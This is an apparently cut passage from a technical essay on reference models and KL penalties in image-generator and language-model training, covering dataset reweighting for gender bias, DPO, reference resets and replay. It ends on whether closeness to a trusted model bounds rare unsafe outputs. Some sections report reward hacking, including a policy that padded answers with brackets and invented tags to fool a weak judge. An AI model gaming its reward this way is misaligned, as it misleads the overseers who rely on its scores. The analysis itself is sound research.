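After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, its pictures came much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had gone wrong. In the weighted caption counts, the 14% reduction shrank to about 1%, and the 6% reduction became a rise of about 1%. These counts describe the weighted data, so they show that the reference moved back toward the unfiltered data. The evidence that the model changed with it is OpenAI's comparison of pictures, which includes no numbers.

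OpenAI used the unfiltered web data as the reference. It left the bias of that data outside the scope of the work and aimed only to stop the filtered model from being more biased than the unfiltered one, so even complete success would still have meant mostly male CEOs. OpenAI could have used the same classifier with a different reference. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019), whose approach OpenAI adapted, estimates the weights from a small reference dataset instead. If half the people in that dataset were women, against 20% in the large one, pictures of women would get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and pictures of men 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the optimum would be equal shares of women and men.

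According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images for the next version and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. However, less filtering did not produce a balanced mix, as the people the model drew by default tended to be white, young and female.

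### Quality filters

Filters unrelated to safety can also shift the reference. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited the filter used for DataComp, a public benchmark for building datasets of captioned pictures. The filter uses CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption and keeps the top 30%. A similar filter produced LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion.

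Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" failed the filter more often than captions with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than those in any other common language, which is unsurprising since CLIP learned from English text. In a sample of about 11,000 pictures with a single face, Amazon's face-analysis software labelled 42.1% more pictures male than female before filtering and 63.9% more after. Hong and colleagues call this *exclusion amplification*, because the filter removed a larger share of the group that was already smaller.

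The jump looks larger when measured as the surplus of men than as their share of the faces, which rose from about 59% to 62%. A second labelling method, which compared the faces with a database of people who had stated their own gender, gave a smaller shift, from about 56% to 58%. The pattern also reversed with age. Girls passed more often than boys, but older women passed less often than older men. A developer who checked only the overall gender share would miss most of these differences.

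### Which part of the data?

Even for a fixed dataset, "the share of women in the data" can mean several things. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's output with its training pictures for 62 occupations. For each occupation, the study used 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation and 500 pictures generated from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". Women made up about 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and about 10% in the generated ones. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) still uses these figures as its example of a model exaggerating the bias in its data.

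But many of those captions mention gender, while the prompts don't. When the caption contains no gender words, only about 10% of the engineers in the training pictures are women, the same share as in the generated pictures. People tend to mention gender when it's unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics have captions that mention gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. So pictures captioned just "engineer" or "mechanic" show a higher share of men than the training pictures of those jobs as a whole.

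Seshadri and colleagues define amplification as the increase in distance from a 50/50 split, so the engineer gap is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. They then narrow the comparison to captions that resemble the prompts. The table gives the gap averaged over occupations and prompts.

| Training captions in the comparison | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
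| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| The 500 captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 |

About a third of the original gap remains in the last row. The remaining gap varies by prompt, from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of".

They also reversed the test by using the training captions themselves as prompts, which cut the gap to 0.68 points. That figure makes the model look better than it should, because captions such as "female mechanic" already specify the gender. For captions without gender words, the gap was 2.05 points, which is small but statistically significant.

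These results fit the training loss, which pulls the model toward the pictures that go with each caption, not toward the average of all pictures of engineers. For a short prompt, the relevant reference is the set of pictures with similarly short captions. A developer who wants "an engineer" to yield the 25% share would have to change what the model learns from short captions, for instance by rewriting the training captions to be more like users' prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest.

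The sampling procedure can add a skew of its own. Image generators like Stable Diffusion start from noise and remove it in steps. At each step, a setting called *guidance* exaggerates the difference between the prediction with the prompt and the prediction without it. If guidance of strength w acted directly on finished pictures, it would multiply each picture's probability by

$$\left(\frac{p(\text{picture}\mid\text{prompt})}{p(\text{picture})}\right)^{w}$$

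Suppose the model has learned that 25% of engineers and 50% of people in general are women. At w = 1, the weight on women is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the weight on men is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, so women make up 10% of the output. The real procedure works step by step and may not give this figure, but a skew of that size could arise even if training introduced no error.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, measured how sampling settings change the skew in a fixed model's output. On a set of faces in which age correlated with gender, the output was less skewed than the data with low guidance and few steps, and more skewed with high guidance. For "A portrait photo of a lawyer", changing only the number of steps varied the share of men from Stable Diffusion 2.1 between 94.9% and 98.7%. They suggest that a very large number of steps comes closest to the distribution the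 model learned. A developer who finds more men in the output than in the data should therefore check the sampler before attributing the difference to training.

### Penalties toward training-set ratios

Some researchers have made the training data's ratios an explicit target. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied models that recognise what is in a picture. In one dataset, men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures, but the trained model labelled the cook a man in only 16%.

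Their correction works at prediction time and does not change the model's weights. It requires the predicted share of men for each activity, over the whole test set, to stay within five percentage points of the training share. The algorithm labels all the pictures, penalises labels that push a share outside that range, and labels the pictures again, for up to 100 rounds. In the cooking example, this raised the share of men from 16% to 20%, well below the required minimum of 28%. Across all activities, average amplification fell by 40.5%, from 0.042 to 0.025, while accuracy fell from 24.14% to 24.01%. On a second task, recognising objects, amplification fell by 47.5%, with almost no change in accuracy.

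Part of the amplification comes from forcing the model to choose one label. If every cooking picture had a 33% chance of showing a man, always choosing the likelier label would produce no men at all. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, therefore looked at the predicted probabilities, and found amplification there too, of 3.2 points on average. Their method searches all the distributions that meet the training ratios for the one with the lowest KL divergence from the model's predictions. The solution is

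$$q^*(y)\;\propto\;p_\theta(y)\,\exp(-\lambda\cdot\phi(y))$$

where p_θ is the model's distribution, φ measures how much a prediction contributes to breaking each constraint, and λ is as large as the constraints require. This is the optimum from RLHF again, with a penalty for broken ratios in place of the reward. The correction has two references: the training set fixes the gender ratios, and the model's original predictions fix everything else. If every cooking picture had a 16% chance of showing a man, reaching 33% would mean multiplying the odds of "man" by about 2.6.

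The correction lowered average amplification in the probabilities from 0.032 to −0.005 and the number of activities outside the five-point margin from 109 to 5. Accuracy fell from 23.2% to 23.1%. Amplification in the final labels fell by only 30.9% because the model still had to assign one label to each picture.

Both methods assume that new pictures have the same gender ratios as the training set, which was true of these test sets by design. Recognition, unlike generation, has a right answer for each picture. If men were the cooks in half of the cooking pictures a recogniser was used on, keeping its predicted share of men near 33% would force it to mislabel some of those pictures.

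### Mixing pretraining data into RLHF

InstructGPT shows what a pull toward data does for a language model that already has a KL penalty. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage. They added a term to the objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\ln\pi(x)\big]$$

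This is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, averaged over documents from the training data of GPT-3, the base model. They set γ to 27.8 and the KL penalty weight β to 0.02. They used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode, which doubled the training time. The table shows results for the largest models.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining data |
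|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (score) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, questions that need some arithmetic (score) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 25.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Winogender, "he" or "she" for a job (entropy, bits) | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |

A stronger KL penalty didn't achieve the same recovery. In tests on the smallest model, with GPT-3 as the reference policy, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The losses on the standard tests remained, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty compares the models only on customers' prompts, over answers that the policy writes, so it doesn't directly constrain behaviour on other text. The data term covers the whole range of web documents.

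The data term brought back more than reading skills. On Winogender, an entropy of one bit would mean no preference between "he" and "she". RLHF alone lowered the entropy, and adding the pretraining data returned it almost exactly to GPT-3's level. The measure doesn't show whether the preferred pronoun was the stereotyped one. Some of the gain in truthfulness also disappeared. Pulling a model toward the data restores whatever the data contain, including habits the developer was trying to train away.

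### Are data the neutral choice?

The case for treating data as the neutral reference rests on four premises:

1. A developer who trains toward the data adds no preference of their own.
2. "The data" names one definite distribution.
3. That distribution records how the world is.
4. A reference with these properties is the right default, and anyone who wants to depart from it has to justify the change.

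Developers add preferences when they assemble the data. OpenAI decided which pictures were too explicit, and the DataComp filter's cutoff was chosen for its results on benchmarks such as image classification. A defender of using data as the reference can reply that these decisions weren't about gender. If the unfiltered data still exist, reweighting the filtered data, as OpenAI did, can also undo the shifts that a filter causes. But this makes the raw web crawl the standard, and a crawl already depends on who posts pictures and in which languages.

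The share of women in the engineer pictures was 25% across all captions, 10% for captions without gender words and about 40% for captions with them, which suggests that the data doesn't provide a single reference distribution. The model learns the share that matches each kind of caption, because the training loss uses the pictures paired with each caption. But this is a weak argument that the data is neutral. The 10% figure partly reflects the habit of mentioning gender when it is unexpected, so a developer who accepts that figure also accepts this captioning convention.

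Web data also record what people photograph, publish and describe, which differs from how the world is. If women appear in sexualised pictures more often than men, that is a fact about publishing. An image generator that matches web pictures could be defended as accurate because it is supposed to model pictures. That defence is fair for a model built to study the web, but for other uses it abandons the claim that the data show how the world is.

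Once a developer can pull the same weights toward a different dataset, keeping the web's mix is also a decision, and it needs a reason as much as any other. One reason is that nobody picked the mix for its result, and anyone with access to the dataset can check whether the model matches it. The data also cover far more behaviour than a developer could specify by hand, as InstructGPT's recovery on reading tests showed. These are good reasons to use data for grammar, general knowledge and the many other things a developer doesn't want to change, but they don't justify keeping the web's share of female CEOs in particular.

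## Using a model as the reference, and which model

Unlike a dataset, a model gives some probability to anything the policy writes, so it can serve directly as the reference in a KL penalty. The developer still has to choose which model to use, and the choice makes a good deal of difference to which behaviors the penalty preserves.

| Reference | What it preserves | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
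| Base model | The range of things the model could do after pretraining | Assistant habits that are rare in raw text |
| Supervised fine-tuned model | The style and content of the demonstrations | Good answers that the demonstrations made unlikely |
| Previous iterate (the policy one update ago) | The latest behaviour, whatever it is | Sudden changes only |
| Running average of recent versions | Behaviour over the last stretch of training | Fast changes, but not slow drift |
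| Stronger outside model | That model's habits, good and bad | The trained model's own strengths where the two differ |
| Several models at once | Outputs that all of them make fairly likely | Outputs that any one of them makes very unlikely |

### Base model or fine-tuned model

Suppose a base model answers a factual question directly only 5% of the time, because on web pages a question is often followed by more questions. The fine-tuned version answers directly 90% of the time, and the developer wants 95%. Under the closed-form optimum, the reward for a direct answer must exceed the reward for anything else by 5.9β if the base model is the reference, but by only 0.75β if the fine-tuned model is. The difference is larger with the base model because the penalty then opposes the change that fine-tuning already made, and the reward has to produce that change again. This is a good reason to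 use the fine-tuned model as the reference, as developers usually do.

The penalty also makes the fine-tuned model's mistakes harder to correct. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested one such model, built on Mistral-7B, on pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. The model gave the higher-scored answer the higher probability in only 43.5% of pairs. Length probably explains part of this, since better answers are often longer and longer strings are less probable, but the penalty pulls toward those probabilities whatever their cause.

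### The reference in direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a widely used alternative to RLHF from 2023, has no separate reward model and no explicit penalty term, yet the reference is built into its loss. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the derivation. It starts from the closed-form optimum and solves for the reward:

$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$$

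Z is impractical to compute, but it cancels from the gap between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Putting that gap into the standard preference formula gives the probability that a person prefers answer *w* to answer *l*:

$$P(w\succ l)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts π to make the recorded choices probable under this formula. An answer's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. In the earlier example with a 10/90 reference and β = 1, the policy that ends at 21/79 therefore fits a 70/30 preference perfectly, even though it produces the less popular answer nearly four times as often as the more popular one.

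DPO restrains the policy less than an explicit penalty does. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so the policy can make both answers ten times less likely without changing the loss, and the lost probability goes to text outside the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi note that the KL constraint holds only at the ideal solution, not during the training that leads to it. If each pair appears in the data only once, with one winner, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, for any β. To prevent this, a variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the loss with a squared error around a fixed target gap.

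#### How strong should the pull be?

Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO on about 64,000 preference pairs, using each starting model as its own reference. The models' scores are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4's answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last column shows how often the trained Mistral model assigned the higher probability to the better answer.

| β | Mistral-7B score | Tulu-2-7B score | Mistral ranks the pair correctly |
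|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate text | 70.4% |

Earlier recipes for both models had used β = 0.1, so a weaker pull was better, but only up to a point. At 0.005, the Mistral model ranked pairs best but wrote its worst answers. As β fell, the probabilities of a few tokens moved very far from the reference, especially that of the token that ends an answer, so outputs grew longer. This may explain the worse answers. A penalty on whole answers can't prevent such extreme shifts in a few tokens. These are small models from 2024, and the best β may well differ for current ones.

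Liu and colleagues also tried removing the reference from the formula. They prove that this is equivalent to maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus, which is the same as using a uniform reference. Without the reference, the Mistral model scored 12.84 at its best setting, with answers averaging 745 tokens, compared with 16.25 and 359 tokens for DPO. Reference-free methods that work better replace the reference with another restraint. SimPO, for example, divides each answer's log-probability by its length and requires a minimum gap between the winner and the loser.

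### References that have lost a behaviour

Developers often want a small final model, so they *distil* a large one, which means training a small model on the large one's outputs, and then tune the small model with itself as the reference. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue for tuning the large model first and then distilling it. Distillation drops rare behaviour, and a behaviour that is almost absent from the reference is hard to recover because the policy rarely samples it and the penalty discourages it when it does appear.

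The sampling half of this argument is stronger. Cha and Cho write that the penalised reward goes to minus infinity as the reference's probability goes to zero, but this assumes that the policy's own probability doesn't shrink too. In the closed-form optimum, the reward advantage needed to offset a low reference probability grows only logarithmically as that probability falls. At β = 0.1, an advantage of 1.4 is enough to raise an output from one in a million to about even odds. But a policy that starts at one in a million will almost never sample the output, so training will almost never reward it.

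Their claim that DPO gets almost no gradient from a pair the reference badly misranks needs a similar correction. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the gap in the DPO formula is zero for every pair, so all pairs get the same initial push. Learning slows only later, by an amount that depends on β. If the reference favours the wrong answer by 999 to 1, then when the policy reaches even odds, the push is still two-thirds of its starting strength at β = 0.1 but only one five-hundredth at β = 1.

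Cha and Cho compared tuning before distilling with distilling before tuning on mixtures of bell curves, where they could delete a target cluster from the reference, and on SmolLM2, a family of small language models. Tuning first gave higher reward and hit the target more precisely in both tests. The language-model test is weaker evidence about rare behaviour than the title suggests, because its target was a model that the researchers had distilled at low temperature, which concentrates it on common text. They also tuned a 360-million-parameter model in the tune-first order and a 135-million-parameter one in the other, so size may account for some of the difference.

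### A stronger model from outside

The reference can be a different model from the starting model. Liu and colleagues kept the same two starting models but used more capable models as the DPO reference. The table shows the best score across values of β.

| Reference | Reference's own score | Mistral-7B after DPO | Tulu-2-7B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model itself | – | 16.25 | 10.46 |
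| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference helped in only two of the four cases, and in both the reference was related to the model in training. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference must be compatible with the trained model, but admit they have no good way to measure compatibility. Two related pairs are weak evidence for that conclusion, and Tulu's gain of 0.7 points on 804 prompts could be noise.

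The Mistral gain is large, but much of it may be imitation of the reference. The trained model scored almost exactly the same as the reference, and the best β with this reference was 1.0, a hundred times the best value when the model was its own reference. Imitation is useful for moving one model's abilities into another, but someone who only wanted a better 7B model could have used the reference itself.

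### Several references at once

A developer might like the knowledge of one model and the manners of another, and penalise distance from both. Let the weights α_i add up to one. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the penalties combine:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)=\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\prod_i\pi_i(y)^{\alpha_i}}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi)-\ln C$$

$$\bar\pi(y)=\frac{1}{C}\prod_i\pi_i(y)^{\alpha_i},\qquad C=\sum_y\prod_i\pi_i(y)^{\alpha_i}$$

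C doesn't depend on the policy, so training against several penalties is the same as training against one penalty toward the weighted geometric mean of the references. If one generator draws CEOs as 90% men and 10% women, and another draws them 50/50, equal weights give √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.671 for men and √(0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.224 for women. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives 75% men and 25% women. The forward direction of KL would instead produce the plain average, 70/30.

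The difference is much larger for rare outputs. If one reference gives an output 10% and the other gives it one in a million, the plain average is about 5%, while the geometric mean is about 0.03% before rescaling. With the geometric mean, a very low probability from any single reference can nearly rule out an output, so adding a model to the mix is a poor way to restore behaviour that another one lacks.

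*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution for this objective. An earlier method, multi-reference preference optimisation (MRPO), used an approximation that amounts to a weighted harmonic mean, which would give about 79/21 for the same two generators.

Combining several references has not worked well in practice. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with seven references of up to 14 billion parameters. On a safety dataset, six of the seven references, each used alone in ordinary DPO, beat every combination. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, one combination had the highest average accuracy, though by little more than the error bars, and the other combinations did worse than six of the seven single references.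 Some combinations failed to train because the numbers overflowed.

Wu and Echarghaoui infer that the reference is little more than a check on grammar and that its identity hardly matters. This seems to conflict with what Liu and colleagues found, but the two groups measured different things. Wu and Echarghaoui counted how often the trained model gave the preferred answer a higher probability per token, whereas Liu and colleagues had the models write answers. The table on penalty strength above shows how much the results of these two methods can differ. Wu and Echarghaoui also tested the harmonic approximation and a weighted sum of DPO losses, so their result doesn't rule out the exact geometric mean.

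### References that move with the policy

With a frozen reference, the penalty on further progress keeps growing as the policy improves. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms also limit how far each update can move the policy from its previous version. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, does this by *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update.

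He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two restraints conflict because the policy must stay near both the initial model and the current one as these drift apart. They replace the restraints with two weighted KL penalties, α toward the initial model and 1 − α toward the current one. This is equivalent to a single penalty toward the weighted geometric mean of the two models, by the result above. If the initial model draws 90/10 and the current one has reached 50/50, equal weights give an effective reference of 75/25.

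He and colleagues say that the moving reference lets the policy reach high-reward outputs that were previously out of range. Working out where the process ends suggests a more modest reading. Let ℓ₀ be the log-odds of output A over output B in the initial model, ℓ_t the log-odds after t rounds, and Δr their reward gap. If every round reaches its optimum, then

$$\ell_{t+1}=\alpha\,\ell_0+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_t+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

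and the sequence settles at ℓ₀ + Δr/(αβ). An ordinary penalty toward the initial model with weight αβ has exactly the same optimum. With β = 1, equal weights and a reward of 1 for each picture of a woman, the generator ends at 45% women, just as it would with a plain penalty at β = 0.5.

The double penalty still did better in the experiments. On prompts that ask for help, with a 72-billion-parameter model as judge, ordinary PPO beat the initial model 81% of the time, and the two versions with a double penalty beat it 88% and 90% of the time. They also earned more reward at the same KL distance from the initial model, which a lower β alone would not explain. Any advantage must therefore come from the path training takes, not from a different ideal endpoint.

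*EMA Policy Gradient* uses a smoother kind of moving reference, an exponential moving average of the policy's weights. After each update, the reference keeps most of its old weights and mixes in a small fraction of the policy's new ones. If that fraction is 1% and the policy moves steadily, the reference trails it by about 99 updates. The pull is then roughly proportional to the policy's recent speed, not its total distance from where it started. If the policy stops, the reference catches up and the pull disappears, so a running average steadies training but doesn't permanently protect anything in the initial model.

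### Resetting the reference

*Reference resets* move the reference in jumps. The developer trains against a frozen copy for a while, replaces it with the current policy, and carries on. If each stage reaches its optimum, every stage multiplies the last distribution by the same factor, so after k stages

$$\pi^{(k)}(y)\;\propto\;\pi^{(k-1)}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi^{(0)}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

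The last expression is the optimum for a single run toward the original reference with penalty weight β/k. At β = 1, the 90/10 CEO generator would draw women 23% of the time after one stage, 45% after two and 69% after three. Outputs with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, so a correct answer that was rare under the first reference stays rare relative to equally rewarded outputs, however many times the reference is reset.

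On this account, a developer could lower β instead of using resets. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, on a task where models summarise Reddit posts. They used a large reward model as the true judge, trained a smaller reward model on preference data labelled by the large one, and trained the policy using only the smaller model's scores. The table shows how often the true judge scored the policy's summary above a reference summary.

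| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed KL penalty | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed β did as well as the resets. The most direct comparison was between β = 0.3 with resets and β = 0.06 without, which should be equivalent after five stages. The reward from the smaller model was similar by then, but the true judge's score was much higher with resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/i in stage i did better than a fixed β but worse than the resets.

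Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to where the smaller reward model is accurate. They argue that its mistakes are often sharp peaks, where a slight change to an answer raises the score but barely changes the quality. Late in each stage, after the reward levels off, training drifts toward flatter regions with fewer such peaks. In their Pythia 1B run, the gradient's size, the drop in reward under small random changes to the weights, and the reward model's error all fell at this point. A reset then anchors the next stage in the region where the reward model is accurate, whereas a decaying β keeps pulling training toward the original model.

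The theory behind this assumes outputs that vary continuously, which text doesn't, and three curves falling together don't prove causation. Ackermann and colleagues provided better support in a further experiment, where they dropped the reference and penalised large gradients directly. This beat the KL penalty in every final comparison they ran with a learned reward model.

Resets are also less reliable outside the summarisation task. On the general instructions in AlpacaFarm, they scored 17.4% against 16.9% for a fixed penalty with a 0.5B model, but 49.2% against 52.8% with a 3B model. With a 1.5B model, they beat the fixed penalty in one of three repetitions. They also need many more training steps, since each stage has to continue well past the point where the reward stops rising. In DPO, which has no reward model to exploit, resets brought no consistent gain.

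### Dropping the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models now leave out the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of language models, calls this common practice and cites GLM-4.5, another open model, as a precedent. It omits the penalty because doing so lets the policy move more freely and caused neither over-optimisation nor unstable training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the penalty because a reference model has to be held in memory beside the policy, and the two didn't fit on the developers' two graphics processors. According to Ackermann and colleagues, however, the Kimi team kept the penalty for stability.

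Nothing pulls these models back to a fixed point during training, but they still have references of a sort. They start from a fine-tuned or base model, and clipping discourages each update from moving far from the previous iterate, though both *Olmo 3* and *Aryabhata 2* loosened the clip on increases in probability.

Whether that is safe depends mostly on the source of the reward. Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without a penalty under three kinds of reward. For the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the reward came from either an exact check or a language model grading the answer, and they measured true accuracy in both cases. For AlpacaFarm, they measured the win rate against reference answers.

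| Task and reward | Model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, exact check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, exact check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
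| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

With an exact check, the KL penalty made the smaller model worse and hardly affected the larger one. With a judge that the model could fool, leaving out the penalty hurt performance. Without it, the 1.5B model fell from 37.5% to 1.9% while training on a judge that could see the correct answer. In a similar run, the smaller model had learned to fill its answers with brackets and invented tags, which raised the judge's score.

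The judge was a weak 1.5-billion-parameter model, and only the 0.5B mathematics figures average several runs, so the size of the collapse may not carry over to stronger judges. The direction of the result still fits the original reason for the penalty, which is that a learned reward becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the outputs the reward was trained on, while an exact check does not. The gradient penalty's results show that a developer with a learned judge needs some restraint on the policy, but not necessarily a reference model.

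### A KL penalty compared with replay

Exact checks remove one reason for a reference, but a reference may still be needed to stop the model from losing abilities it already has. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, show that such losses occur even when the set of training problems never changes. Their standard algorithm, GRPO without a KL penalty, learns nothing from a problem when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. As the policy changes, so does the set of problems it learns from, and it can lose skills on the others. If a skill declines until the policy never samples a correct answer, nothing in the training restores it.

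Tracking the success rate on each test problem separates learning from forgetting. *Attained gain* is the rise from the initial success rate to the best one so far, and *unrecovered loss* is the fall from that best rate to the current one. An overall improvement can hide a large loss. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B had an attained gain of 28.2 points and an unrecovered loss of 17.5, so it finished 10.7 points up.

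Their remedy is *replay*. The algorithm stores correct answers from earlier in the run and adds the ordinary training loss on a sample of them, favoring problems that the policy often gets wrong. This amounts to a forward KL penalty toward the stored answers, so replay also has a reference, which comes from the policy's own correct answers. The table compares replay with standard training. *Coverage* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

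| Task and model | Base coverage | Coverage, standard | Coverage, replay | Unrecovered loss, standard → replay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-3B | 63.6% | 54.0% | 62.7% | 9.6 → 3.4 |
| Maths, Llama3.2-3B | 60.2% | 42.7% | 57.8% | 7.7 → 1.7 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 68.8% | 75.5% | 17.5 → 4.5 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 84.8% | 70.3% | 83.7% | 7.9 → 4.1 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 85.8% | 80.0% | 83.5% | 6.3 → 3.2 |
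| Coding, Llama3.2-3B | 80.8% | 69.8% | 77.9% | 9.1 → 6.6 |

Shen and colleagues then tried a KL penalty toward the base model at β = 0.001 and 0.01. On mathematics, both settings limited learning and still caused more forgetting than replay, and the models finished with lower accuracy and coverage. On coding, the stronger penalty kept most of the base model's coverage and reduced forgetting, but the models learned far less than with replay.

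Their explanation is that a frozen reference can preserve only the abilities it already has. Suppose the base model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and training raises this to 80%. The penalty pulls the policy back toward 10%, and when every sampled answer is correct, nothing else in training on that problem changes the policy. Replay instead pulls the policy toward the correct answers. On coding, the base models could already solve 81–86% of the problems at least once, so staying close to them protected most of the ability to solve those problems. On mathematics, that share was 60–77%, so more depended on what the models learned during training.

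The mechanism is convincing, but base coverage may not fully explain the difference between the two tasks. The best base model's coverage on mathematics was only 3.5 points below the weakest's on coding, and the tasks differ in many other ways. Replay didn't widen coverage in these six cases, as every model finished slightly below its base. It did widen coverage on a set of letter-for-digit puzzles, where Qwen2.5-3B's coverage rose from 22.4% to 31.8% with standard training and to 59.4% with replay.

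Replay protects only answers that a checker has marked as correct. It does not directly preserve tone, behavior on other subjects, or anything else that a KL penalty compares across whole outputs. If a learned judge replaced the checker, the store would also collect answers that the judge had wrongly accepted, and replay would keep reinforcing them.

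## Whether staying close to a trusted model keeps behaviour safe

A KL penalty covers everything a model writes in training, including behaviour that nobody thought to check. Many developers therefore treat it as a safety measure as well: if the reference model behaves well, a policy that stays close to it should too. The argument has three premises:

1. The reference rarely does the bad thing, such as deleting a user's files.
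2. A small KL divergence from the reference keeps rare outputs rare.
3. The reference is a faithful copy of behaviour that people trust.

The third premise is needed because much of the trust in a reference model comes from trust in the people it imitates. A base model imitates human writers, so people expect it to avoid what those writers would avoid.

### How much a KL budget allows

Let q be the probability of the bad output under the reference and p its probability under the trained policy. Sorting outputs into two bins, bad and other, can't raise a KL divergence, so

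$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The table shows the largest p that this allows.

| KL divergence (nats) | q = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% |

The second premise therefore holds only for very small divergences. These are worst cases, which a policy reaches only if all of its allowed divergence goes toward making the bad output more likely. Training does not push it to do that unless the reward favours that output.

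The same divergence can also carry very different risks. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. At n = 60,000 the divergence is about 10 nats, but the method can make an output at most 60,000 times as likely. A one-in-a-million output therefore stays below 6%, although a divergence of 10 nats could in general raise it to 76%.

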